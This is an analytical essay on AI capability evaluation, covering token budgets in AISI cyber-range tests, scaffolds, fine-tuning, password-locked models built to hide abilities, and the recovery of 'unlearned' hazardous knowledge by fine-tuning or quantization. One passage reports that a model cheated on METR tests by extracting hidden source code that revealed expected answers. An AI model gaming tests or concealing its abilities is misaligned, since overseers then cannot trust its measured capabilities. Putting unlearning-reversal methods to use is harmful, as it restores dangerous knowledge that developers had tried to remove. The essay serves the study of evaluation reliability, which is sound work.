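The simplest change to a test is to let the model run longer. For years this made little difference, because agents tended to lose track of the task. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain took more tokens than the last. Even so, a run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, which is little obstacle to an attacker.

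AISI normally stops each run at 2.5 million tokens, and within that limit GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it also solved the sixth every time once the institute removed the limit. The model's weights hadn't changed, so the longer runs reversed the claim that it couldn't do this task reliably. AISI knows that its usual limit understates what models can do, but keeps it to compare models over time, since without it the best ones succeed too often for the test to measure them.

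AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a graph of the results can look as if the model's ability ends at that task length.

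AISI summarises results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. For models from the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A forecast based only on the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' abilities and their rate of improvement.

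### Breaking into simulated networks

AISI also builds whole simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, finished 16 steps on average. A newer model thus reversed the earlier result, although its success also depended on a large token budget.

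Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI also noted that results were still improving at the token limit. A few weeks later it received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model with updated weights, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Further training seems to have reversed the result. A statement that Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower would have needed correcting within weeks, but AISI's report of what the first checkpoint did is still accurate.

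Both ranges were weakly defended and contained a route that AISI had planted for the attacker to find. AISI then spent five months building a harder range with neither weakness. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
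| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. As well as applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

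Twelve successes in a row also put a lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's reliability, just as a row of failures would put an upper bound on it. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times out of 12 only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions is probably above 78%.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways in which those conditions were unusual. The models ran without the safeguards that limit help with hacking in public use. The network had automatic defences, but no security staff watching for intruders. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. The result therefore supports the claim that both models can take over a hardened network from a starting point inside it when nobody is defending it. It doesn't show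 that they could do so from outside or without getting caught. A true claim that a model can do a task stays true when the model is given more tools or time, but it may not hold when defenders are added, because they make the task harder.

The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models is a successor reversal. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or a different prompt, and the Astra successes don't show whether it could have. Other evidence suggests that most of the difference comes from the models. The security company Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra and Sol on a separate set of 226 hacking challenges, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, states that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

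### When a richer setup adds little

More elaborate scaffolds do not always raise scores. Turtayev and colleagues tried to solve their last few challenges with Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of attack at once and keeps the most promising. It solved no more than their simpler scaffold, and more attempts with ReAct worked better. On a harder collection called NYU CTF, *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) used a scaffold built for hacking to raise the number solved from 8 to 18 out of 200, leaving 91% unsolved.

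In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on long software tasks, compared its own simple scaffolds with two more elaborate ones, Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their models. Neither tool had a clear advantage, which is evidence against the idea that testing with a simple scaffold always misses a large part of what a model can do. By then, models had learned in training to plan, use tools and recover from errors, so scaffolds that prompt them to do these things may have helped less.

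McFadyen and colleagues found equally mixed results when they raised token budgets above the highest level testers commonly use. The gains below are averages over six models.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
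| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. Gains on the two software tests were small because testers already gave models large budgets, which had captured most of the benefit. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software scores by about 25%. HealthBench scores barely changed even with more than 600 times the usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for instance by running code, and a model that gives medical advice has no such check.

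One method can raise scores even when another has little effect. On HealthBench, longer runs did almost nothing, but letting models resubmit their answers raised the share that passed by 14.2 points, counting each model's best answer. This gain is less useful than the one on software repairs because the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so getting the benefit would require a way to pick out the best answer.

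Extra effort also can't make up for every difference between models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period it covered, and that models trained with more computing power scored higher at any token budget. Matching a model trained with ten times the computing power took roughly 25 times as much computation at the time of use. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well short of the end, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. This is better evidence of a limit than a single low score, because the model stopped improving while it still had room to continue.

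A richer scaffold can raise a score without helping the model do the task. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR believes that a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. A tester comparing two scaffolds therefore has to check how the model succeeded before crediting the higher score to elicitation.

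These null results give some support to claims that a model cannot do something, if those claims name the methods tried. When a model levels off despite several kinds of scaffold, more tokens and repeated submissions, it is harder to blame any one of them for the failure. But a plateau under one scaffold is much weaker evidence, as GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, because the scaffold may be discarding what the model needs to make progress.

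## Fine-tuning, and the line between revealing an ability and adding one

Fine-tuning a model can produce behaviour that no prompt has produced, sometimes after a single training example. But a success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret than one from a better prompt or a longer run, because the training may have added the ability.

### Why a little training can work where prompts fail

In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, a developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, called demonstrations. For each pair, the training software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of the good answer, then adjusts the weights to raise that probability. People looking for a better prompt usually can't calculate which change would help, so they have to try new wordings and see whether the score goes up.

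A demonstration can also show a model what the tester wants. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" A model that could give any of them may need only one demonstration to pick the right kind. In a simplified version, a learner has 1,024 possible rules for a task, and one well-chosen example fits only one of them. That example removes ten bits of uncertainty, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, even if its label is just "yes" or "no". The example can identify the right rule only if that rule is already among the 1,024.

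Fine-tuning can improve a model by changing very few of its weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred numbers can't store much knowledge, so most of what those models could do must have come from the weights that training didn't change.

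### Password-locked models

To measure how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, researchers need models that they know have them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models by training them to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. One, a coding model with 7 billion weights, wrote good programs when the prompt included the password and otherwise wrote programs like those of a poor model with 1 billion weights. The team then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

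| Training given to the locked model | Hidden performance restored |
|---|---|
| One good demonstration, on tasks with long answers | Often most of it |
| A few hundred answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it |
| Any number of demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B | Only part of it |
| Rewards for correct answers, starting from passable attempts | Most of it |
| Rewards for correct answers, starting from very poor attempts | Little or none |

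The multiple-choice questions probably took more examples because the letter of the right option contains much less information than a whole program. Fine-tuning on one category of maths problems also restored performance on the others. Fine-tuning on one group of subjects in a multiple-choice exam mostly restored performance on the other groups, even when each group had its own password. Questions about one subject could hardly have taught the model another, so this is good evidence that the training revealed an ability.

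Fine-tuning sometimes failed to restore abilities that the models certainly had. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, training on reference explanations left a large gap in performance. The gap closed only when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate, and a tester would not normally have those. Training by reward failed on maths when the locked model imitated a model so weak at maths that training almost never found a correct solution to reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning stalled on the sorting-robot puzzles in much the same way. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities using demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Since weak demonstrations restored only part of the locked models' performance, that test may have understated what Claude 3 could do.

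Felix Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared several elicitation methods in *The Elicitation Game*. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built some with a tougher lock using circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity. On multiple-choice questions, prompts alone recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning unlocked the models with the tougher lock. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

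Abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to restore. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the tasks well, which may have made the good answers easier to recover. They also trained some very small models with the lock in place from the start, and these needed two to four times as many examples to unlock.

### Abilities that form before ordinary prompts show them

A hidden ability can also arise during normal training, without a lock. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training images. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced these reliably after about 8,000 steps, and others did not.

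The team saved copies of the models during training and tried two other ways to get the images. The prompts were lists of numbers, so the team could exaggerate the blue, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). They also tried strengthening the component for "blue" in the model's internal activity. Both methods worked consistently from about 6,000 training steps, and neither worked before then.

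Park and colleagues did no further training on the saved copies, so they can't have taught the copies anything. Between about 6,000 and 8,000 training steps, the models could draw small blue circles, but not in response to ordinary prompts. When the team put the part of a finished model that processes the prompt into earlier copies, ordinary prompts worked from about the same step as the two other methods. Later training therefore seems mainly to have connected the prompts to an ability the models already had, and a little fine-tuning may do the same for a language model.

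A similar gap appeared with photographs of celebrities. A model trained for 2 million steps never learned to draw women with hats from ordinary prompts, but from about 500,000 steps onward, researchers could get it to draw them by changing its internal activity. Most of the evidence comes from tiny images of simple shapes, so it shows that abilities can form in this hidden way, but not how often they do in large language models.

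### Knowledge that came back after "unlearning"

Developers have also tried to make a finished model unable to do something by removing dangerous knowledge from it. Unlearning methods train the model to do badly on chosen material while keeping its other abilities. This is much cheaper than filtering the material out of the training data and retraining from scratch. If the model then fails questions about dangerous viruses, for example, its developer may conclude that the knowledge is gone.

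Several teams have overturned such conclusions. RMU, a leading unlearning method, disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous material. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RMU-treated models on just ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous abilities.

Retraining a model on the facts it was made to forget may simply teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They applied unlearning to two groups of facts, such as the years of unrelated events, chosen so that knowing one group would not help anyone guess the other. They then retrained the model on 628 questions from one group and tested it on 157 from the other. For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy returned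 to at least 88% of what the model without unlearning reached after the same retraining.

The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery. If the untreated model scored 80%, the treated one would score about 70%, which is 83% of the way from guessing to full recovery. Most of the knowledge had still survived.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the retraining didn't teach the tested facts. They made up people with random birthdays and took a model that had never seen them. After retraining on some of the birthdays, it scored at most 31.2% on the rest. When they first taught a model all the birthdays and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods kept its accuracy below 35% even after retraining. Unlearning can therefore pass the test, though perhaps only for facts a model learned recently in fine-tuning. Passing doesn't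 prove the facts are gone, since a method might hide each one separately. The test also can't show whether unlearning has removed a skill such as coding, because a skill doesn't divide into independent facts.

Fine-tuning on one subject can even restore forgotten knowledge of another. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on the forgotten biology material also brought back knowledge of hacking. A few relevant samples fully restored the forgotten knowledge. Unrelated samples did not, although Łucki and colleagues had restored knowledge with ten unrelated examples. How well unrelated examples work seems to depend on the unlearning method. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces a method that held up better than the other methods tested under fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, but it was still vulnerable to training on related documents. None of the methods in that comparison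 was robust to fine-tuning. A company that keeps control of the weights can reapply the unlearning after each round of fine-tuning, but it can't do this to copies that other people hold.

### Recovery by rounding the weights

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, recovered knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, without any training. Quantization is a common way to make a model smaller and cheaper to run by storing each weight less precisely. The team tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's general usefulness, on models meant to forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. On average, the treated models kept 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and this rose to 83% after quantization to 4 bits per weight.

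The recovery happens because unlearning usually changes each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Quantization rounds every weight w in a group to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest weight in the group, ignoring signs) / 2^(N − 1)

and N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and N is 4, so Δ is 0.1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step would be 0.00625 and the two values would stay different. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that when this happens to enough weights, the rounded version of the treated model becomes almost the same as the rounded version of the original.

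This kind of rounding uses no examples and adds no information about Harry Potter. Any information about the novels in the rounded model's output must therefore have come from the treated model's weights. This makes the result better evidence of existing knowledge than most fine-tuning results, although these experiments did not involve dangerous knowledge.

### More durable removal

Newer unlearning methods hold up better when a model's weights are rounded. *KUDA* (2026) reports that a model's ability to use hazardous knowledge stayed about as low after 4-bit and 8-bit quantization as before, though 4-bit quantization somewhat reduced its general usefulness. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that looks for weight settings where nearby settings also lack the knowledge, so that a small rounding error doesn't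 bring it back. The method consistently reduced how much of the knowledge returned.

Fine-tuning remains harder to resist. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing unlearning methods mostly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which retraining easily restores. The paper's method targets weaker patterns instead, and retraining then restored less knowledge of hazardous biology and hacking.

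*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports how the model Qwen3-8B scored on hazardous biology questions before and after unlearning. The model scored 64.8% before unlearning and 38.9% after a standard method. Fine-tuning on 100 samples raised its score to 61.0% after 25 steps and 64.5% after 100 steps. With the paper's new method, the score after 100 steps was 58.4%. The paper describes this as "substantially suppressed", but it is only 6.4 points below the original score. The new method slows the recovery, but these results don't support a claim that the model can no longer answer the questions after fine-tuning.

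### The objection that fine-tuning teaches

Someone who said that a model couldn't do a task may reply that training is how models gain abilities. David Lewis said he couldn't speak Finnish, and learning it later in a course would not have proved him wrong. On this view, success after fine-tuning is no evidence of what the earlier model could do.

Harding and Sharadin accept part of this objection. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights, so the tuned model is strictly a new model. But if the tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training, they count its success as indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. They also suggest that the computing power needed could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

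Their reply works well for the ten unrelated examples, which contained nothing about the hazardous material and were far too few to teach a broad body of knowledge. The best explanation is that the knowledge was still in the weights and the unlearning had only made it harder to get out. So the developers' claim that the model had lost the knowledge was probably false when they made it.

However, the amount of computing used is only a rough guide to whether training revealed an ability or added one. It matters more whether the training data could have taught the model what it later showed. A single example that contains the answer to a test question can teach that answer with very little computing. Deeb and Roger's 628 questions required much more training than ten examples, but they are just as convincing because they couldn't have supplied the answers to the other 157. Recovery is therefore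 weaker evidence when researchers retrain a model on the forgotten material itself. The method in *BLADE* (2026) and a rival method both did worse under that test, but some of the recovery may have been ordinary learning.

The reply is much less useful when the dataset is large and specific to the task. Suppose a model answers 5% of questions about a country's tax law correctly, and a developer trains it on 100,000 similar questions with worked answers. If it then scores 85%, the training could easily have taught it most of what it needed. But the score doesn't settle whether the original model knew tax law, because it may have known the law and kept giving its answers in the wrong form.

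The developer could learn more by testing the model early in the training. If it reached 80% after ten examples that didn't cover the rules in the test, it almost certainly knew most of the law already. If its score rose only as the examples covered more rules, the training probably taught it the law. The developer could also run the same training on a model that had never read any tax law. A similar rise would show that the dataset alone was enough.

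### Measuring how much the training taught

Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure this, called excess description length (EDL). Before the model trains on each example, the tester records how many bits of information it would need to get the right answer, given its own predictions. A fifty-fifty guess costs one bit, and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. If ℓᵢ is the cost of example i and L is the finished model's average cost on new examples, then

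EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of one bit per question, and both finish at 0.1 bits. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 after one example, so its EDL is 0.9 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily and averages 0.55 bits, so its EDL is about 450 bits. The two models score the same as each other before and after training, but the second took in about 500 times as much information. *Bits That Count* tested the measure on several families of models, with tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension, and found that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach a similar level.

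A model may learn the required answer format within a few examples, which can look like a revealed ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The measure's result also depends on the training method. A sudden rise in the score does not prove that an ability was already there, because the success rate on the sorting-robot puzzles also rose suddenly, and that is one of the better examples of training that added an ability.

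### Where to draw the line

There may be no sharp line between revealing an ability and adding one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) suggests that training reveals an ability if it makes the model more likely to do things it could already do within a given budget of attempts and search. Training adds an ability if it lets the model do things it previously couldn't do within that budget. Without a budget, almost no training would count as adding an ability, because unlimited attempts would eventually produce almost any answer.

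Their analysis shows how large an apparent gain can be when training only changes probabilities. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, which turns a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering correctly into a 69% chance. A tester who had tried the starting model only ten times would almost certainly have seen no correct answer and might say that the training added the ability, but after 30,000 attempts the tester would very probably have seen one and would say that the training revealed it. If the starting chance were 1 in 10⁹⁴, like UNIFORM's chance of printing one particular 20-token answer, the same training would make no practical difference.

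Someone deciding whether to release a model's weights may care less about whether fine-tuning reveals a dangerous ability or adds it than about how much data the fine-tuning takes. If ten examples are enough, almost anyone with the weights can do it, but far fewer people can if it takes 100,000 expert answers. This is one reason for a developer to fine-tune a model on dangerous tasks before releasing it. If people can only prompt the model through a website, neither result shows that they could get the ability out of it.

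## From one model's failure to a verdict on a method

People often judge a whole approach to building AI by one model's failure on a test. Suppose a language model fails to plan a delivery route. A critic might conclude that this model can't plan, that today's language models can't plan, or that no system trained to predict text could ever plan. The broader the conclusion, the more it depends on assumptions that the test can't establish.

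| Claim | Extra premise it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This model cannot plan | The testers' conditions would have revealed the ability if the model had it | The same weights succeed under other permitted conditions |
| Today's language models cannot plan | The other models share whatever made this one fail | Any current language model succeeds |
| No system trained to predict text could plan | Every such system must share whatever made this one fail | Any such system succeeds, now or later |

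The two broader claims cover different systems as well as different background conditions. Testing more models can support a claim about today's models, because their number is limited. A claim about a method also covers systems that nobody has built, so it needs an argument that something all such systems share prevents them from succeeding. The critic also has to define the method, or nobody can tell whether a later success counts against the claim.

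### Old failures cited as current limits

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) collected cases in which language researchers made systems look less capable than they were. One began in 2017, when Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered the passages in a reading test called SQuAD in a way that fooled many leading systems but not people. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the altered passages. Even so, an award-winning paper from 2020 cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". The systems Jia and Liang tested had not even been pretrained, meaning trained on large amounts of general text before learning a specific task.

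Researchers often study old models because careful analysis takes time. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. A reader who compares such papers with announcements of new models is comparing older models' weaknesses with newer models' successes. On one test of common sense, for example, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the later model DeBERTa scored 96%. DeBERTa is similar enough to BERT that researchers could usually have run the same analysis on both.

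Bowman also warns about tests built from a model's mistakes. People write questions and keep only the ones the model gets wrong. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly would score zero on such a test, and similar models would do badly too. These tests help researchers find weaknesses, but the scores don't measure how often a model fails in general. Still, one paper cited results on a test of this kind to claim that language models ignore negation.

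Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. Bowman deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes, because developers try to keep successes and fix failures in each new generation of models. This helps explain why claims of ability also tend to last when models change, although a new model could still lose an ability that the old one had.

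Bowman also criticises hype, including a 2018 paper's claim that machine translation had reached human level. But exaggerating a system's weaknesses can backfire on people who worry about its harms. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who said it couldn't work, even when they are right that it is biased.

### What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons

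The perceptron, a neural network from the late 1950s, multiplies each feature of its input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) examined what such a machine can't compute. They aimed to understand well-chosen cases thoroughly rather than develop a very general theory.

The simplest case has two inputs, each on or off, and the machine must answer "yes" when exactly one is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The requirements are:

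- When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t is at least 0.
- When only one input is on, the answer must be "yes", so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t.
- When both are on, the answer must be "no", so w₁ + w₂ is at most t.

But if w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t. The requirements contradict each other, so no amount of training can find weights that work. Minsky and Papert proved more generally that, to tell whether an odd number of inputs are on, a perceptron needs at least one feature that depends on every input.

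Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the two-input problem. This unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. If the inputs have weights of 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, one active input gives a total of 1 and switches the output on, while two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and leave it off. The proof about simple perceptrons doesn't cover such networks because they have more than one layer.

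Minsky and Papert knew this. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension [to more layers] is sterile" and asked for research to confirm or reject it. Many readers nevertheless took the book as showing that neural networks were a dead end. O'Toole (2026), in *Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls the judgement "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". Today's language models are networks with many layers. The theorem from 1969 still holds because it rests on a property shared by every perceptron it covered, but the judgement about deeper networks had no such support.

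The doubt was reasonable at the time. Suitable weights for a deeper network may exist without anyone knowing how to find them, and in 1969 researchers had no good general method for training the units in the middle layers.

### Form and meaning

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that training a language model on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Their argument did not depend on any one model's score, because they reasoned that all such models learn from form, the text itself, while meaning connects language to something outside it.

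Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with an imaginary octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people. It learns the patterns in their messages and eventually impersonates one of them. Then the other person asks how to use some sticks to fend off a bear. They argue that the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, reply that an octopus that had read twenty years of the world's internet traffic might well have something sensible to suggest. They agree that it couldn't recognise a bear or pick up a stick, but they think "understanding" covers several abilities. Understanding "door" may mean using the word correctly in a sentence, pointing to a door, or realising that someone who shouts "door!" while carrying a heavy load wants help. A system can have some of these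 abilities without the others.

Bowman considers Bender and Koller's argument sound under some common definitions of meaning. But under those definitions, even a translation program that had built a detailed model of the world from text would be working without meaning, so the argument is not a basis for predicting how well the program translates. Some researchers who cited the argument missed this. One paper used its conclusion to motivate a new training technique, although models trained with that technique would still learn from form alone.

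Bender and Koller made some predictions about behaviour. They gave the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered poorly, and they argued that neither GPT-2 nor any other pure language model could do such sums. GPT-3, which also learned only from text, could do them. Their argument about meaning may still be right, but GPT-2's failure was weak evidence about what other text-trained models could do.

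### Can language models plan?

In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that "auto-regressive LLMs cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". Autoregressive models write one token at a time.

They had strong evidence about the models of the time. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, and neither fine-tuning nor asking for step-by-step reasoning helped much. Performance fell further when the researchers renamed the actions and objects, which makes no difference to conventional planning software. They took this as a sign that the models were recalling something like a plan from their training data rather than working one out.

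Much of this evidence comes from PlanBench, a set of planning tests that the group began in 2022. Its main test has 600 problems about rearranging three to five blocks. Mystery Blocksworld contains the same problems with the names disguised. The first three rows below come from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), and the other rows come from *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

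| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with several agents and planning software | | 100% |

The two sets of results aren't fully comparable. La Malfa and colleagues used 50 problems per run, and another language model compared each plan with a reference answer. That grader might reject a valid plan that differs from the reference. When it graded GPT-5.4's unaided answers three times, the scores varied by an average of 6.8 percentage points. But these limitations can't explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. A critic who had tested only GPT-5.4 could have concluded that language models still couldn't plan when the names were disguised, while another current model was solving nearly every problem.

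A harder test with stricter checking gave a similar result. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight areas from a 2023 planning competition. Some tasks involved hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program verified every plan.

| System | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Tasks with disguised names solved |
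|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planning software) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight areas despite the random names, so similar tasks in its training data may have helped it. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names than with the usual ones, so recalling familiar plans is a poor explanation of its success.

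Later models have also contradicted some narrower denials. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) left out Floortile, in which robots paint a grid of tiles, on the grounds that no existing method achieved non-trivial accuracy on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 Floortile tasks, more than any of the three conventional planners. Kambhampati and colleagues had found that GPT-4 did worse at a graph-colouring problem when it criticised its own answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro improved its Olympiad result to gold-medal level by repeatedly criticising and repairing its own proofs.

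The older results are still cited. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) states that standard autoregressive models "fail reliably" on Blocksworld problems with more than a few blocks, and cites work from 2023 and 2024. The word "standard" may limit the claim to older kinds of model, but a reader could easily take it to describe the best models in 2026.

### How the critics reply

Valmeekam and colleagues retested their claim soon after o1-preview appeared, and called the model's score a "quantum improvement". They also argued that o1 was a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", because OpenAI had trained it to produce and use long chains of private reasoning. On this view, its success didn't refute what they had said about ordinary language models.

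The original paper offers some support for this reply. The critics wrote in a footnote that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the original prompt or training, so they had hinted at the restriction beforehand. Their results also remain good evidence about the models they tested. But their claim was about autoregressive models in general, and DeepSeek-R1 is one. Its developers trained it further with reinforcement learning, and it solved 157 of the 360 harder tasks without tools. The critics also concluded that the rush to build agents from language models was worrying because the models couldn't plan. That conclusion depends on the claim covering whatever models people put into agents, including those trained to reason.

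Critics can also say they were asking for reliability, which is a stronger argument. On problems with 6 to 20 blocks, o1-preview's success rate fell to about 24%. Given 100 Blocksworld problems with no solution, it recognised only 27 as impossible and produced a full but useless plan for 54. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. A conventional planner solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost, and guaranteed that its plans were correct.

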